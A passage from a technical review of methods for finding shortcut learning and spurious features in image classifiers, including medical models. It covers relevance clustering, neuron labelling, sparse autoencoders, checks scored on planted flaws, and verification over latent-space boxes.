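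| z = (z1, z2) | Score of A | Relevance of joint | Relevance of tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3.5 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| (0, 1) | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

An analyst with all three kinds would see three clusters, one of which is caused by the tag alone. In the original toy collection, every arthritic knee has both features, so all the maps are the same. Pahde and colleagues had a similar problem when they looked for unusual neurons. They had added a timestamp to pictures of the digestive tract and static noise to heart recordings, but neither clearly stood out. They suggest a method that describes the typical strategies for a class as well as the unusual ones. It fits several overlapping clusters to the latent relevances and treats the centre of each as a prototype, which an analyst can inspect even if it represents most of the images.

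Once an expert has identified a faulty cluster, the analyst can turn it into a concept direction. Pahde and colleagues fit a direction that separates the cluster from other images, rank the remaining images by how far they lie along it, and have a person check those at the top. They then correct the labels and refit. In two collections, this method found rulers in pictures and pacemakers in X-rays that earlier annotators had missed. The direction and the corrected labels are also the inputs that the tests for named features need.

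*Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) describes three programs for this work. The first computes relevances, the second clusters them, and the third displays the clusters beside the original images in a web browser. The first two save effort, but a person still has to recognise what the images in a cluster share.

### Scoring every neuron against two lists

SemanticLens reduces this inspection by labelling neurons automatically. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, released it as a preprint in January 2025, and Fraunhofer HHI, the lead researchers' institute, lists a version published in Nature Machine Intelligence that August. According to the preprint, the method works as follows:

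1. For each neuron, find the images that activate it most strongly and crop them to the parts responsible. About 30 examples per neuron were enough in the tests on ImageNet.
2. Pass the crops through a vision-language model such as CLIP, which represents pictures and text as vectors in one shared space. The average of the crops' vectors, θ_k, represents neuron k.
3. Write one list of valid features for the class and one of spurious features, and convert each description into a vector with the same model.
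4. Score the neuron against the valid list:

   a_k = max over v of [s(θ_v, θ_k) − s(θ_0, θ_k)]

Here s is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, θ_v represents a listed feature, and θ_0 represents an empty description. The method scores the neuron against the spurious list in the same way. It then uses an extension of LRP to measure how relevant each neuron is to the class. The next step is to inspect the relevant neurons that match neither list.

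The last step lets SemanticLens find features that nobody listed. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, some neurons relevant to the class "ox" matched none of the available descriptions. The examples that activated these neurons most strongly showed Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. In the training pictures, farmers plough with oxen and palm trees stand in the background. Dreyer and colleagues classed these features as spurious, along with carts, and classed features such as curved horns and a wide muzzle as valid.

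To see whether the spurious features could produce the label, they generated pictures with no ox in them and compared the network's "ox" scores for these with its scores for pictures of real oxen. An AUC near 1 means that real oxen almost always score higher than the generated pictures. The AUC was above 0.98 for an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart alone. When all three appeared together, it fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five labels for more than half of these pictures.

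None of these features is therefore enough on its own, but together they often bring "ox" close to the top. Testing each candidate separately would have missed most of the effect. The experiment does not show how much a palm tree raises the score of a real ox. Measuring that would require pairs of pictures with and without the tree.

Dreyer and colleagues audited 26 more ImageNet classes, and in every class at least one relevant neuron did not match any valid feature. The network used snow as evidence for "shovel", children for "screwdriver" and Black people for "steel drum". How serious this is depends on the contract for the model, which may allow snow some influence on "shovel". The result also depends on how complete the list of valid features was, since a neuron for a valid feature missing from the list would also count as unmatched.

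They also used a vision-language model trained on skin images to examine a melanoma classifier. Their list of valid features followed the ABCDE rule, which dermatologists use to check a lesion's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. The classifier had neurons for several of these signs, but also for red skin, blue plasters and the scale bar of a ruler. Red skin and plasters were strongly relevant to the harmless class, and scale bars were slightly more relevant to melanoma.

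The team disconnected 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output that they had labelled spurious. This barely reduced the model's sensitivity to spurious features, and accuracy still fell by more than 20% when they tinted harmless lesions red. Retraining on data without the affected images, and with artifacts pasted onto random pictures, worked much better. The 40 neurons evidently did not carry all the spurious information, even though the audit had scored every neuron in the layer.

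### Looking for neurons that don't fit in

SemanticLens needs a set of images to describe a neuron. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, do without one by having the network generate its own examples. Their method assumes that a detector for something foreign to the task, such as a watermark, will behave differently from most other neurons in its layer:

1. For each neuron, start from random noise and adjust the image step by step until it activates the neuron strongly. Repeat this a few times.
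2. Run these images through the network and record the average activation of every neuron in the layer. This gives a vector r_i for neuron i.
3. Compute the distance between each pair of neurons, d = √((1 − cos(r_i, r_j)) / 2). It is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are opposite.
4. Flag neurons that are unusually far from their nearest neighbours.

In ResNet18, one flagged neuron produced images that looked like Chinese characters. To check this interpretation, Bykov and colleagues added random Chinese characters to copies of ordinary photographs. The neuron's activation separated these copies from the originals with an AUC of 0.94. Its nearest neighbours also responded to the characters.

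The results of such a search depend on how many neurons the analyst inspects. In DenseNet121, flagging the most unusual 1% of 1,024 neurons revealed a detector for Chinese characters, but one for Latin text appeared only after the researchers raised the share to 3.5%. Many flagged neurons are harmless. In MobileNetV2, four of the 13 flagged neurons showed patterns typical of Chinese characters.

Developers often adapt networks like these to medical images. When Bykov and colleagues retrained all of DenseNet121's weights on chest X-rays, the Latin text neuron still detected text, with an AUC of 0.81, down from 0.84. On its own, this shows only that the adapted network encodes text, but letters and markers are common on X-rays, so it is a good reason to test whether the network uses them as a shortcut.

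Pahde and colleagues also applied DORA to their melanoma model, where it picked out neurons that respond to rulers and white hair. SpRAy easily found a brightness change that they had added to chest X-rays, but the change was not clearly visible in a map of the X-ray model's neurons. The methods are therefore worth using together.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A layer may encode more features than it has neurons, in which case many features have to share each neuron. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions instead. This second network learns from stored latent representations and has its own encoder and decoder:

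1. The encoder turns z into a long list of strengths, a = max(0, Wz + c). There may be several times as many strengths as coordinates in z.
2. The decoder rebuilds the representation as a weighted sum of directions, ẑ = b + Σ_j a_j d_j, where each d_j has length 1.
3. Training adjusts W, c, b and the directions to minimise ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ_j a_j. The first term penalises inaccurate copies. The second is the *sparsity penalty*, which favours using few directions for each input.
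4. To label direction j, a person or another model looks at the inputs for which a_j is largest.

In the toy case, the autoencoder can rebuild a tagged arthritic knee, (1, 1), in two ways. It can use the joint direction (1, 0) and the tag direction (0, 1), each with a strength of 1, for a total of 2. Or it can use the single diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) with a strength of 1.41, which incurs a smaller penalty. The two features always occur together in the original collection, so the autoencoder would learn only the diagonal. The diagonal's strongest examples would all be arthritic knees, and the person labelling it might write "arthritis" and never notice the tag. Images in which the tag and the joint vary separately would force the autoencoder to learn a separate direction for each.

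The directions describe what the representation contains, so the analyst still needs the readout to work out what each direction contributes to the score. If the readout is a weighted sum with weights w, direction j contributes a_j(w · d_j). The copying error, e = z − ẑ, contributes w · e. This is the part of the score that no direction accounts for, so it is useful for measuring coverage.

An autoencoder's copying error can be small and still contain a feature that has a large effect on the score. Suppose the encoder stored the tag as 0.1 instead of 1, and readout A multiplied it by 30 instead of 3, so that all its scores stayed the same. If the tag and the joint vary independently and each is present in half of the images, an autoencoder that ignored the tag would still reproduce 99% of the variance in z. But its copying error would contain the tag's entire effect of 3 on the score.

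### Sparse features in medical scans

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained sparse autoencoders on representations of 909,873 CT and MRI slices. The representations came from two frozen encoders: BiomedParse, trained on biomedical images, and DINOv3, trained on general images. They kept only the strongest activations in each batch of images, up to a fixed average number per image, instead of using a sparsity penalty. They also required the first part of the list of directions to rebuild the representation by itself, which pushes broad features to the front and specific ones to the back.

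The best autoencoder reproduced 94% of the variance in BiomedParse's representations, but an autoencoder can copy a representation accurately without finding anything meaningful in it. In a control using a version of BiomedParse with random weights, the share still reached 91.5%, although those representations were much less useful for recognising anatomy (an AUC of at most 0.65, compared with 0.907 for the trained encoder).

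Using only ten directions, a classifier for anatomy reached an AUC of about 0.80, or 87.8% of BiomedParse's original AUC. Guessing already gives 0.5, or 55% of the original, so the ten directions kept less than 87.8% of the useful information.

Wesp and colleagues labelled the 100 most coherent directions for each encoder with MedGemma, a medical vision-language model. For each direction, MedGemma wrote a description based on five strongly activating images and details such as the type of scan and the organs shown. A separate run of MedGemma was then given the same images and ranked the true description against four from other directions. The true description came first for 83 of DINOv3's 100 directions and 70 of BiomedParse's, while guessing would give 20 for each.

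The descriptions therefore fit the images they summarise. It is less clear whether they fit other images that activate the same direction, because the second run included only the images used to write them. The 100 directions were also a favourable selection from several thousand. No radiologist checked the labels, and Wesp and colleagues name such a check as an important next step.

### Sparse features that connect layers

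Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, apply *cross-layer transcoders* to vision transformers. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and alternates between attention, which passes information between patches, and small networks that process each patch separately. Whereas a sparse autoencoder copies the representation at one layer, a cross-layer transcoder takes the input of one of the small networks and learns to reproduce its output and the outputs of later ones. Both tools use only a few features at a time, and their training combines a copying error with a sparsity penalty.

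Because the transcoder's weights connect features across layers, an analyst can estimate how strongly one feature promotes another. Chen and colleagues used this to search for shortcuts automatically, by looking for features that have a large weight towards a class but are rarely active in pictures of it. They combined pictures from three collections to avoid depending on one. The search found graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", as Neuhaus and colleagues had found earlier.

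Interventions support the connections. For 50 ImageNet classes, the team set the ten features with the largest weights to their average values. The CLIP model's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, while doing the same to random features did not lower it. A DINO model's accuracy fell less, from 76% to 62%.

They also tried to correct a bird classifier that relied on image backgrounds. Suppressing features that mattered for only one type of background raised its accuracy on waterbirds pictured on land from 48% to 71%, but lowered its accuracy on landbirds pictured on land from 98% to 95%. With two kinds of sparse autoencoder, the same procedure raised the waterbird accuracy to 53% and 56%.

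The rule for recognising a shortcut is less convincing than these interventions. Under this rule, a feature counts as "causal" if it has a large weight and is often active with the class. The tag in the original toy collection would therefore count as causal for readout A, because every arthritic knee has one. A rare but genuine sign of disease could look like a shortcut, because it would have a large weight but seldom appear. Combining collections helps only if some of them lack the shortcut. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs do not fully capture causal relations, that transcoders reflect attention only indirectly, and that a person still has to interpret the features.

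### When a feature is spread over many neurons

SemanticLens and DORA examine neurons one at a time, so they can miss a feature that no neuron represents alone. One example is the encoder that outputs u1 = z1 + z2 and u2 = z1 − z2. Tagged arthritic knees activate u1 most strongly, and untagged arthritic knees activate u2 most strongly. A labelling model could reasonably call both neurons "arthritis". Both labels would match the valid list, so the audit would report full alignment even if the readout were equivalent to A.

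Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, examined how cleanly real networks separate such features. They trained ResNet18 on skin images in which coloured patches appeared beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. For each neuron in the layer before the output, they computed a heatmap of the image regions that drive it and measured how much of the highlighted area fell on the patch.

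Some neurons responded almost entirely to the patch and some almost entirely to the lesion. Others switched between the two from one image to the next. Disconnecting the neurons with more than 70% of their highlighted area on the patch raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch from 37% to only 40%. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised it to 51%, and doing both raised it to 56%. In vision transformers, the team found it harder to identify a clear set of neurons that encoded only the spurious feature.

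This fits the melanoma audit, where disconnecting 40 neurons left the classifier sensitive to red skin. Sparse autoencoders should work better because their directions can combine neurons, but one direction can also mix several features. The number of labelled neurons or directions is therefore a poor measure of coverage. The analyst also needs to know how much of the output changes when those neurons or directions change.

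### When the inspected images lack the feature

Any method that describes a neuron by the images that activate it most strongly is limited to the images available. Bykov and colleagues give the example of a neuron in a CLIP model that responds to *Star Wars*. ImageNet lacks suitable pictures, so the ImageNet images that activate the neuron most strongly suggest the wrong meaning. Generated images show the neuron's meaning better because they do not depend on an existing image collection, though a person still has to recognise what they show.

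In medicine, the images missing from an autoencoder's training data may be the ones that matter most. Wesp and colleagues used scans that exclude pathological cases, so their autoencoders could learn directions for organs, scan types and patient groups, but not for tumours. An analyst who applied such an autoencoder to a cancer detector could label every direction convincingly and still have no description of how the detector responds to a tumour.

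The analyst should check whether the copying error rises on images from other hospitals and patient groups, including people with the disease. A rise would indicate that the representation contains something the known directions do not describe.

### When the labels are wrong

Automatic labelling adds a second model, whose errors can carry over into the audit. SemanticLens counts two neurons as similar if the vision-language model places their examples close together. Dreyer and colleagues note that the stripes of a zebra and those of a striped fish may then look alike, even though a network trained to distinguish the animals may represent them very differently. The risk is greater for medical distinctions that the vision-language model has not learned. If that model represents fractures and growth plates almost identically, a neuron for one may receive the other's label.

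A label can also be correct but incomplete. Dreyer and colleagues found a neuron relevant to "ox" that seemed to respond to long fur. They then traced its inputs to an earlier layer and saw that it also depended on grass, so a better description was a long-furred animal on a green field. Unlike long fur, grass does not belong on the list of valid features for an ox.

SemanticLens automatically scores how clear and how similar a neuron's examples are. In studies with more than 218 participants, these scores had correlations above 0.74 with people's judgements. This supports using the scores to find neurons that are hard to interpret. The labels could still be wrong, because people and the vision-language model can agree about a set of pictures while both overlook the detail that activates the neuron.

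A better check is to vary that detail, as Bykov and colleagues did by adding random characters to otherwise identical photographs. If the neuron responds to the characters, that supports the label without relying on the labelling model. Comparing the network's outputs with and without the characters then shows whether they change its answer.

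## How well checks find a flaw unknown to the checker

The audits that turned up padding around aeroplanes and palm trees behind oxen show that a check can find a fault nobody had listed. They do not show how often a check will do so, because nobody knows how many faults those audits missed. A check's *detection rate* is the share of flawed models it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound models it flags. An analyst needs both to judge a check, because one that flags every model has a detection rate of 100% but is useless.

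Suppose 10 of 100 models are flawed, and a check has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. It flags 8 flawed models and 18 sound ones, so only 31% of the flagged models are flawed. Of the 74 models that pass, 2 are flawed, so passing lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 3%.

To measure either rate, researchers need models whose faults they already know. They usually plant a flaw themselves, for example by training a network on X-rays in which a tag marks one class. They then train a sound network for comparison and test whether the check distinguishes the two. A checker who suspects the tag can test for it directly, but one who doesn't has to notice that something is wrong, so what the checker knows beforehand matters a great deal.

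A model does not always learn a correlation planted in its training data. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, assembled audio datasets with and without spurious correlations and found a model that relied on laughter to predict applause. But *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) describes synthetic training data in which a classifier could detect an artifact, although the trained model showed no measurable reliance on it. If researchers counted such a model as flawed, a check that correctly found no flaw would be scored as a miss, so they have to confirm that the model uses the planted feature.

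### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, start from a situation much like the toy case. An engineer receives a network that detects knee arthritis from a hospital's tag, and knows nothing about the tag. To study this, they trained networks for three tasks:

- estimating bone age from hand X-rays, in five classes from infancy to after puberty;
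- grading arthritis from 0 to 4 in knee X-rays;
- recognising ten breeds of dog.

The flawed versions were trained on images with a signal added to one class. The signal was a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

They confirmed each flaw with a *spurious score*:

1. Take images that lack the signal and that the model does not assign to the marked class.
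2. Add the signal to them.
3. Report the share that the model now assigns to the marked class.

A model counted as flawed if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. In the toy case, readout A scores 1, because adding a tag to an untagged healthy knee always produces a diagnosis of arthritis, and readout B scores 0. The readout 2z1 + 0.5z2 − 1 also scores 0, although the tag shifts its output. The experiment therefore compares models that the signal almost completely controls with models that it hardly affects, and leaves out the models in between.

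Adebayo and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation. *Feature attribution* produces a heatmap of the pixels that mattered for an output, TCAV scores the sensitivity to named features, and *training-point ranking* lists the training images that most affected the model's error on a given image. They made three comparisons for each:

- **Known signal:** how closely does the flawed model's explanation of an image with the signal match an ideal explanation that points only to the signal?
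- **Unknown signal:** how similar are the flawed and normal models' explanations of an ordinary image? If they are very similar, an analyst who has only ordinary images gets no warning.
- **False alarm:** how similar are the two models' explanations of an image with the signal? If they are very similar, the normal model looks flawed too.

They compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These results are for hand X-rays and two of the four heatmap methods, the plain gradient of the output and guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network.

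| Comparison | Gradient, tag | Guided, tag | Gradient, blur | Guided, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal (high is good) | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Unknown signal (low is good) | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| False alarm (low is good) | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but they did not reveal the blur even to someone who knew about it. Guided backpropagation did best on the known tag but worst at avoiding false alarms, which suggests that it highlights a conspicuous tag whether or not the model uses it.

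For tagged dog pictures, the similarity between the plain gradient's heatmaps and the ideal "tag only" map was slightly higher for normal models (0.76) than for flawed ones (0.71). A highlighted tag was therefore no evidence that the model relied on it.

The results for unknown signals are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps give no warning of an unknown tag, but by their own rule of thumb a similarity of 0.37 is weak, so the maps did differ. Two normal models trained from different random seeds might differ just as much, and without that comparison, 0.37 does not show whether the flaw caused the difference.

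### Named features and training images

For TCAV, a radiologist marked the parts of the hand that doctors inspect to judge bone age, such as the wrist and the finger joints. Adebayo and colleagues then computed scores for these features and for the planted signals. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when they tested specifically for those signals, but it did poorly on the blur even when they tested for it. It also produced fewer false alarms than the heatmaps.

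The scores for parts of the hand, compared alone, did not differ significantly between flawed and normal models for any signal. Readouts A and B likewise have the same derivative along joint narrowing, so testing only that feature cannot tell them apart.

Another method tested, ACE, cuts images into segments and uses these as candidate features, so nobody has to name the flaw first. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

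Training-point ranking worked when the analyst chose a test image that contained the signal. For such an image, a flawed model's list of influential training images included more images with the signal than a normal model's list did. But images with the signal all came from one class, so the list also looked more consistent. Adebayo and colleagues warn that the flaw can therefore raise a common quality measure, the share of listed images from the same class as the test image, and create false confidence in the model.

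### What 200 people noticed

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed models, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Each person rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers randomly chose who would hear about possible spurious signals beforehand. They compared three explanation methods with a control condition that showed only the model's predictions. The median ratings were:

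| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Flawed model, not told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Among people who had not been told about possible signals, all three kinds of explanation lowered the median rating of flawed models to 3, significantly below the control's 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so these participants doubted the models but did not reject them. The median fell to 2 only among people who saw TCAV scores and had been told about possible signals, and only when the signal was visible.

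The warning also lowered the median rating of normal models from 4 to 3, both among people who saw TCAV scores and among those who saw only predictions. In the TCAV group, the median ratings of normal and flawed models differed by one point with or without the warning, so the warning may have made that group stricter overall rather than better at telling the models apart. The medians are not enough to determine whether it did. They also can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because they do not show how many people would have blocked each model.

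In a human study described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants were worse at predicting a classifier's decisions with uninformative explanations than with no explanation.

### Measuring the information in explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that these similarity measures are hard to interpret. They constructed an ideal heatmap that highlights exactly what the model uses and a random one that contains only noise. On the known-signal measure, these scored 1.000 and 0.965 respectively. The measures also have different units for different kinds of explanation, so they cannot show whether heatmaps work better than training-point ranking.

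Their alternative replaces the human checker with a classifier:

1. For each planted artifact, train 100 flawed and 100 sound models from different starting weights.
2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind, and train a classifier to predict from an explanation whether its model is flawed.
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 30 models of each kind, using images held back from the earlier steps.

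The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy. Since the two kinds of model are equally common, this is the average of the detection rate and one minus the false-alarm rate, and guessing gives 0.5. The random heatmap scored 0.51 and the ideal one scored 0.82.

The method rests on a result from information theory. For a sufficiently good classifier, the training loss in bits is approximately

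1 − D,

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations of flawed and sound models. D is 0 if the two sets of explanations have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy because their classifiers were rarely good enough for the approximation to hold.

They used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes and planted a small square, a stripe or noise across the whole image. The scores were:

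| Collection and artifact | Heatmap | Influential training images | Extracted features |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Every score is above 0.5, so all three kinds of explanation carried some information about the flaw. On 3dshapes, the classifier recognised flawed models at least 98% of the time even from heatmaps of images that lacked the artifact and belonged to a class the artifact did not mark. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that would alert a person.

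An accurate explanation should not allow this. The ideal heatmap scored only 0.49 on such images, because a flawed model and a sound one use the same evidence in them. The real heatmaps must have contained some other trace of how the models were trained, which helps an analyst detect a flaw but not identify it.

### Why both results can hold

Cardozo and colleagues ask whether explanations differ between flawed and sound models. Adebayo and colleagues also ask whether a person would notice a flaw without a sound model to compare the flawed one with. Explanations can differ between the two models even if a person who sees only the flawed one would not notice the flaw.

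For an untagged arthritic knee, for example, layer-wise relevance propagation gives the joint a relevance of 0.5 under readout A and 1 under readout B, and the tag 0 under both. A classifier that has seen many examples from both readouts can learn that 0.5 means a flawed model. A person who has only readout A sees all the relevance on the joint, where it should be, and has no reason to think that 0.5 is too low.

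Cardozo and colleagues also trained and tested the classifier on models with the same artifact, so its training data included 70 examples of the flaw it had to detect. A real checker would not have such examples. A stricter test would train the classifier on squares and stripes and then test it on noise. Until a classifier passes such a test, its score shows that explanations contain information about a flaw, but not that anyone could use this information to find a new kind of flaw.

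### Comparing with a reference model

An analyst who can train a sound reference model can compare the model under review with it directly. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) compare heatmaps from three models: the one under review, a reference trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict a sensitive attribute such as sex. They rank image regions by their importance to each model, then measure how closely the reviewed model's ranking matches the attribute model's after controlling for the reference model's ranking.

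In all but 50 of the 10,000 chest X-rays chosen to plant a shortcut, patients with pleural effusion were women and patients without it were men. The remaining agreement with the sex model was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and how the image was divided, and it fell towards zero as the training data became more balanced.

A probe would have missed the difference between the two models, because with ResNet-50 it predicted sex about as well from the flawed model (AUC 0.924) as from the balanced one (0.909). Comparing heatmaps is much more informative, but the analyst has to name the attribute and have enough balanced data to train the reference model, so this method can confirm and locate only a shortcut that someone already suspects.

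### Automated checkers

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) uses an AI agent to search for a flaw it has not been told about. The agent proposes a feature the model may rely on, generates or edits images to test it, and predicts which new images will get high scores. If the predictions fail, the agent revises its explanation and tries again. It uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it does not need the latent representation.

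Li and colleagues tested an agent that checks its own conclusions on 130 image models with 18 kinds of deliberately planted reliance on visual attributes. Its explanations predicted the models' behaviour better than those of agents that did not check their conclusions. It did less well on unexpected flaws, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when a man wears the apron. Li and colleagues think assumptions built into the underlying language model narrowed the search. This weakness is serious because the method is meant to find flaws that people have not thought of.

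Another ten models each had two flaws. The agent found both in 80% of cases when a model required both features at once, but in only 20% when either feature was enough, probably because it stopped after finding the first. So an analyst should keep looking after finding one shortcut. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so current agents may do better.

Every model in the benchmark has a flaw, so the benchmark cannot give a false-alarm rate. The flaws are also built in rather than learned. A separate detector looks for the feature, and the benchmark lowers the main model's score if the feature is missing. This makes the correct answer certain, but a method that examines latent representations would be examining an artificial construction.

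Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, instead used shortcuts that text classifiers had learned from ordinary training data. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes patterns as rules that a computer can run, such as "the second sentence contains a negation".
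2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that predict a label, and repeats the test on separate data.
3. A language model edits sentences to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and the researchers measure how the classifier's output changes.

Ten patterns survived the second step, and the third step confirmed nine of them for the classifier BERT and six for RoBERTa. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of a contradiction were about ten times higher in the data when this pattern was present, but neither classifier relied on it.

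As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava applied the method to film reviews, where words such as "terrible" predict the label because they express the opinion the classifier should detect. The method flagged none of the 13 patterns it could test as shortcuts. This is encouraging, but the result would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 20% even if the 13 tests were independent.

The shortcuts were not entirely unknown, because researchers had described the main ones years earlier and the language model that proposed the patterns may have been trained on text about them. The method also cannot find a shortcut that no simple rule can express, such as a writing style.

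### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

Natural shortcuts can be much less obvious than a pasted tag, which is easy to see, stays in one place and almost always matches the label. Sex, for example, may affect a chest X-ray through shadows from breast tissue, which spread across much of the image. Of the signals planted in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, the blur most resembles such a diffuse feature, and it is the one the methods missed even when the analyst knew about it. In their later study, Achara and colleagues found that several shortcut patterns can coexist in one dataset, each affecting different images and with its own error rate.

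*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* points out that earlier work on removing shortcuts mainly used artifacts that are either present or absent. The study also tested features that vary continuously, such as a colour cast, and made images that break the correlation very rare. Under these conditions, the clustering method SpRAy had trouble sorting images into the right groups.

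Natural shortcuts can also be weaker than planted ones. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) adds a coloured patch to some of the dog pictures in a training set, varying the share from 0% to 100% in 17 steps. Unlike a comparison of the two extremes, testing the shares in between can show how common a shortcut has to be before a method detects it.

A pasted tag is also connected to the anatomy in the image only through the label, whereas a chest drain often appears alongside other signs of illness. A check that finds the tag may still fail to separate the drain from those signs.

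Researchers can avoid these differences by studying natural flaws, but then they do not know all the flaws a model has. Li and colleagues' agent found that the image model CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms. *UNBOX* (2026) found a classifier that uses the surrounding vegetation to recognise daisies. Neither finding gives a detection rate, because nobody knows what else these models rely on. A test set of known natural shortcuts contains only flaws that someone has already found, so a check will probably do better on it than on the flaws that remain.

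For a particular medical model, the most informative test is to plant several kinds of flaw in copies of it, including weak and diffuse ones, and mix these with sound copies. The people running the check should not know which copies are flawed or what the flaws are. With only 10 planted flaws, a check that finds them all could still have a true detection rate as low as 74% at the usual 95% confidence level, and this figure applies only to flaws like the ones planted.

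## Proving properties over regions of latent space

Tests, including those with planted flaws, cover only the inputs someone tried. A proof can cover every point in a region, including combinations of features that no collected image contains. In *formal verification*, a program called a verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a property the output should have. It proves the property for the whole set, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer.

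The hard part is describing the set of inputs. To verify that a classifier's output does not change with the weather, an analyst would have to define, in pixels, all versions of a photograph that differ only in weather, and nobody knows how to do that. *Neurosymbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* similarly argues that anyone who could define all possible stop signs in pixels could program a detector directly, without machine learning.

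Many verifiers let every pixel change by a small amount. But Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* that turning a face by five degrees can change the pixels a lot. A set of allowed changes large enough to include the turned face would also include many images that look like nothing real. If a latent coordinate tracks the angle of the face or the amount of cloud in an image, the requirement is simple to write because it only has to let that coordinate vary within a certain range while the others stay fixed.

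### A box rule worked by hand

A *box* in latent space is a range for each coordinate. Suppose the two coordinates of the toy case can take any value between 0 and 1, and a radiologist has marked six knees:

| Knee | z1 | z2 | Joint narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | yes |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | yes |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | yes |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | no |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | no |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | no |

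A decision tree can separate the two groups by splitting z1 halfway between 0.2 and 0.8. This gives two rules: the joint has narrowed if z1 is above 0.5, and it has not if z1 is 0.5 or less. Each rule describes a box in which z2 can be anything from 0 to 1.

The analyst can now check the readouts over the whole of each box. Both are weighted sums with no negative weights, so the lowest score occurs at the lower end of each range and the highest at the upper end:

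| Readout | Lowest score, narrowed box | Highest score, normal box |
|---|---|---|
| A: 2z1 + 3z2 − 1.5 | just above −0.5 | 2.5 |
| B: 2z1 − 1 | just above 0 | 0 |

B therefore diagnoses arthritis everywhere in the first box and nowhere in the second, whatever the value of z2. This proof covers infinitely many vectors. Readout A fails the same check, and the verifier can return the counterexample (0.5, 1), which represents a tagged knee with a normal joint that A classifies as arthritic.

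A box also includes combinations of coordinates missing from the data. In the original toy collection, the smallest box around (0, 0) and (1, 1) is the whole square, so it includes (0, 1), the tagged healthy knee that no test image showed. But in a latent space with hundreds of coordinates, most such combinations may not correspond to any possible image, so a counterexample there may not matter.

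For readouts with hidden layers, a simple method, *interval bound propagation*, computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, one layer at a time. These bounds can be too wide. If two units both equal z2 and the output subtracts one from the other, the output is always 0, but the method treats the units as independent and returns a range from −1 to 1. A failed proof therefore does not always mean that a counterexample exists. Exact methods avoid this problem, but their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

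### Box rules from real networks

Feature-Guided Analysis uses a decision tree to learn box rules from real networks, much as in the toy case. It keeps only rules that make no mistakes on the examples used to fit them. A verifier could then check the network's output over each box, but the study that introduced the method left this step to future work.

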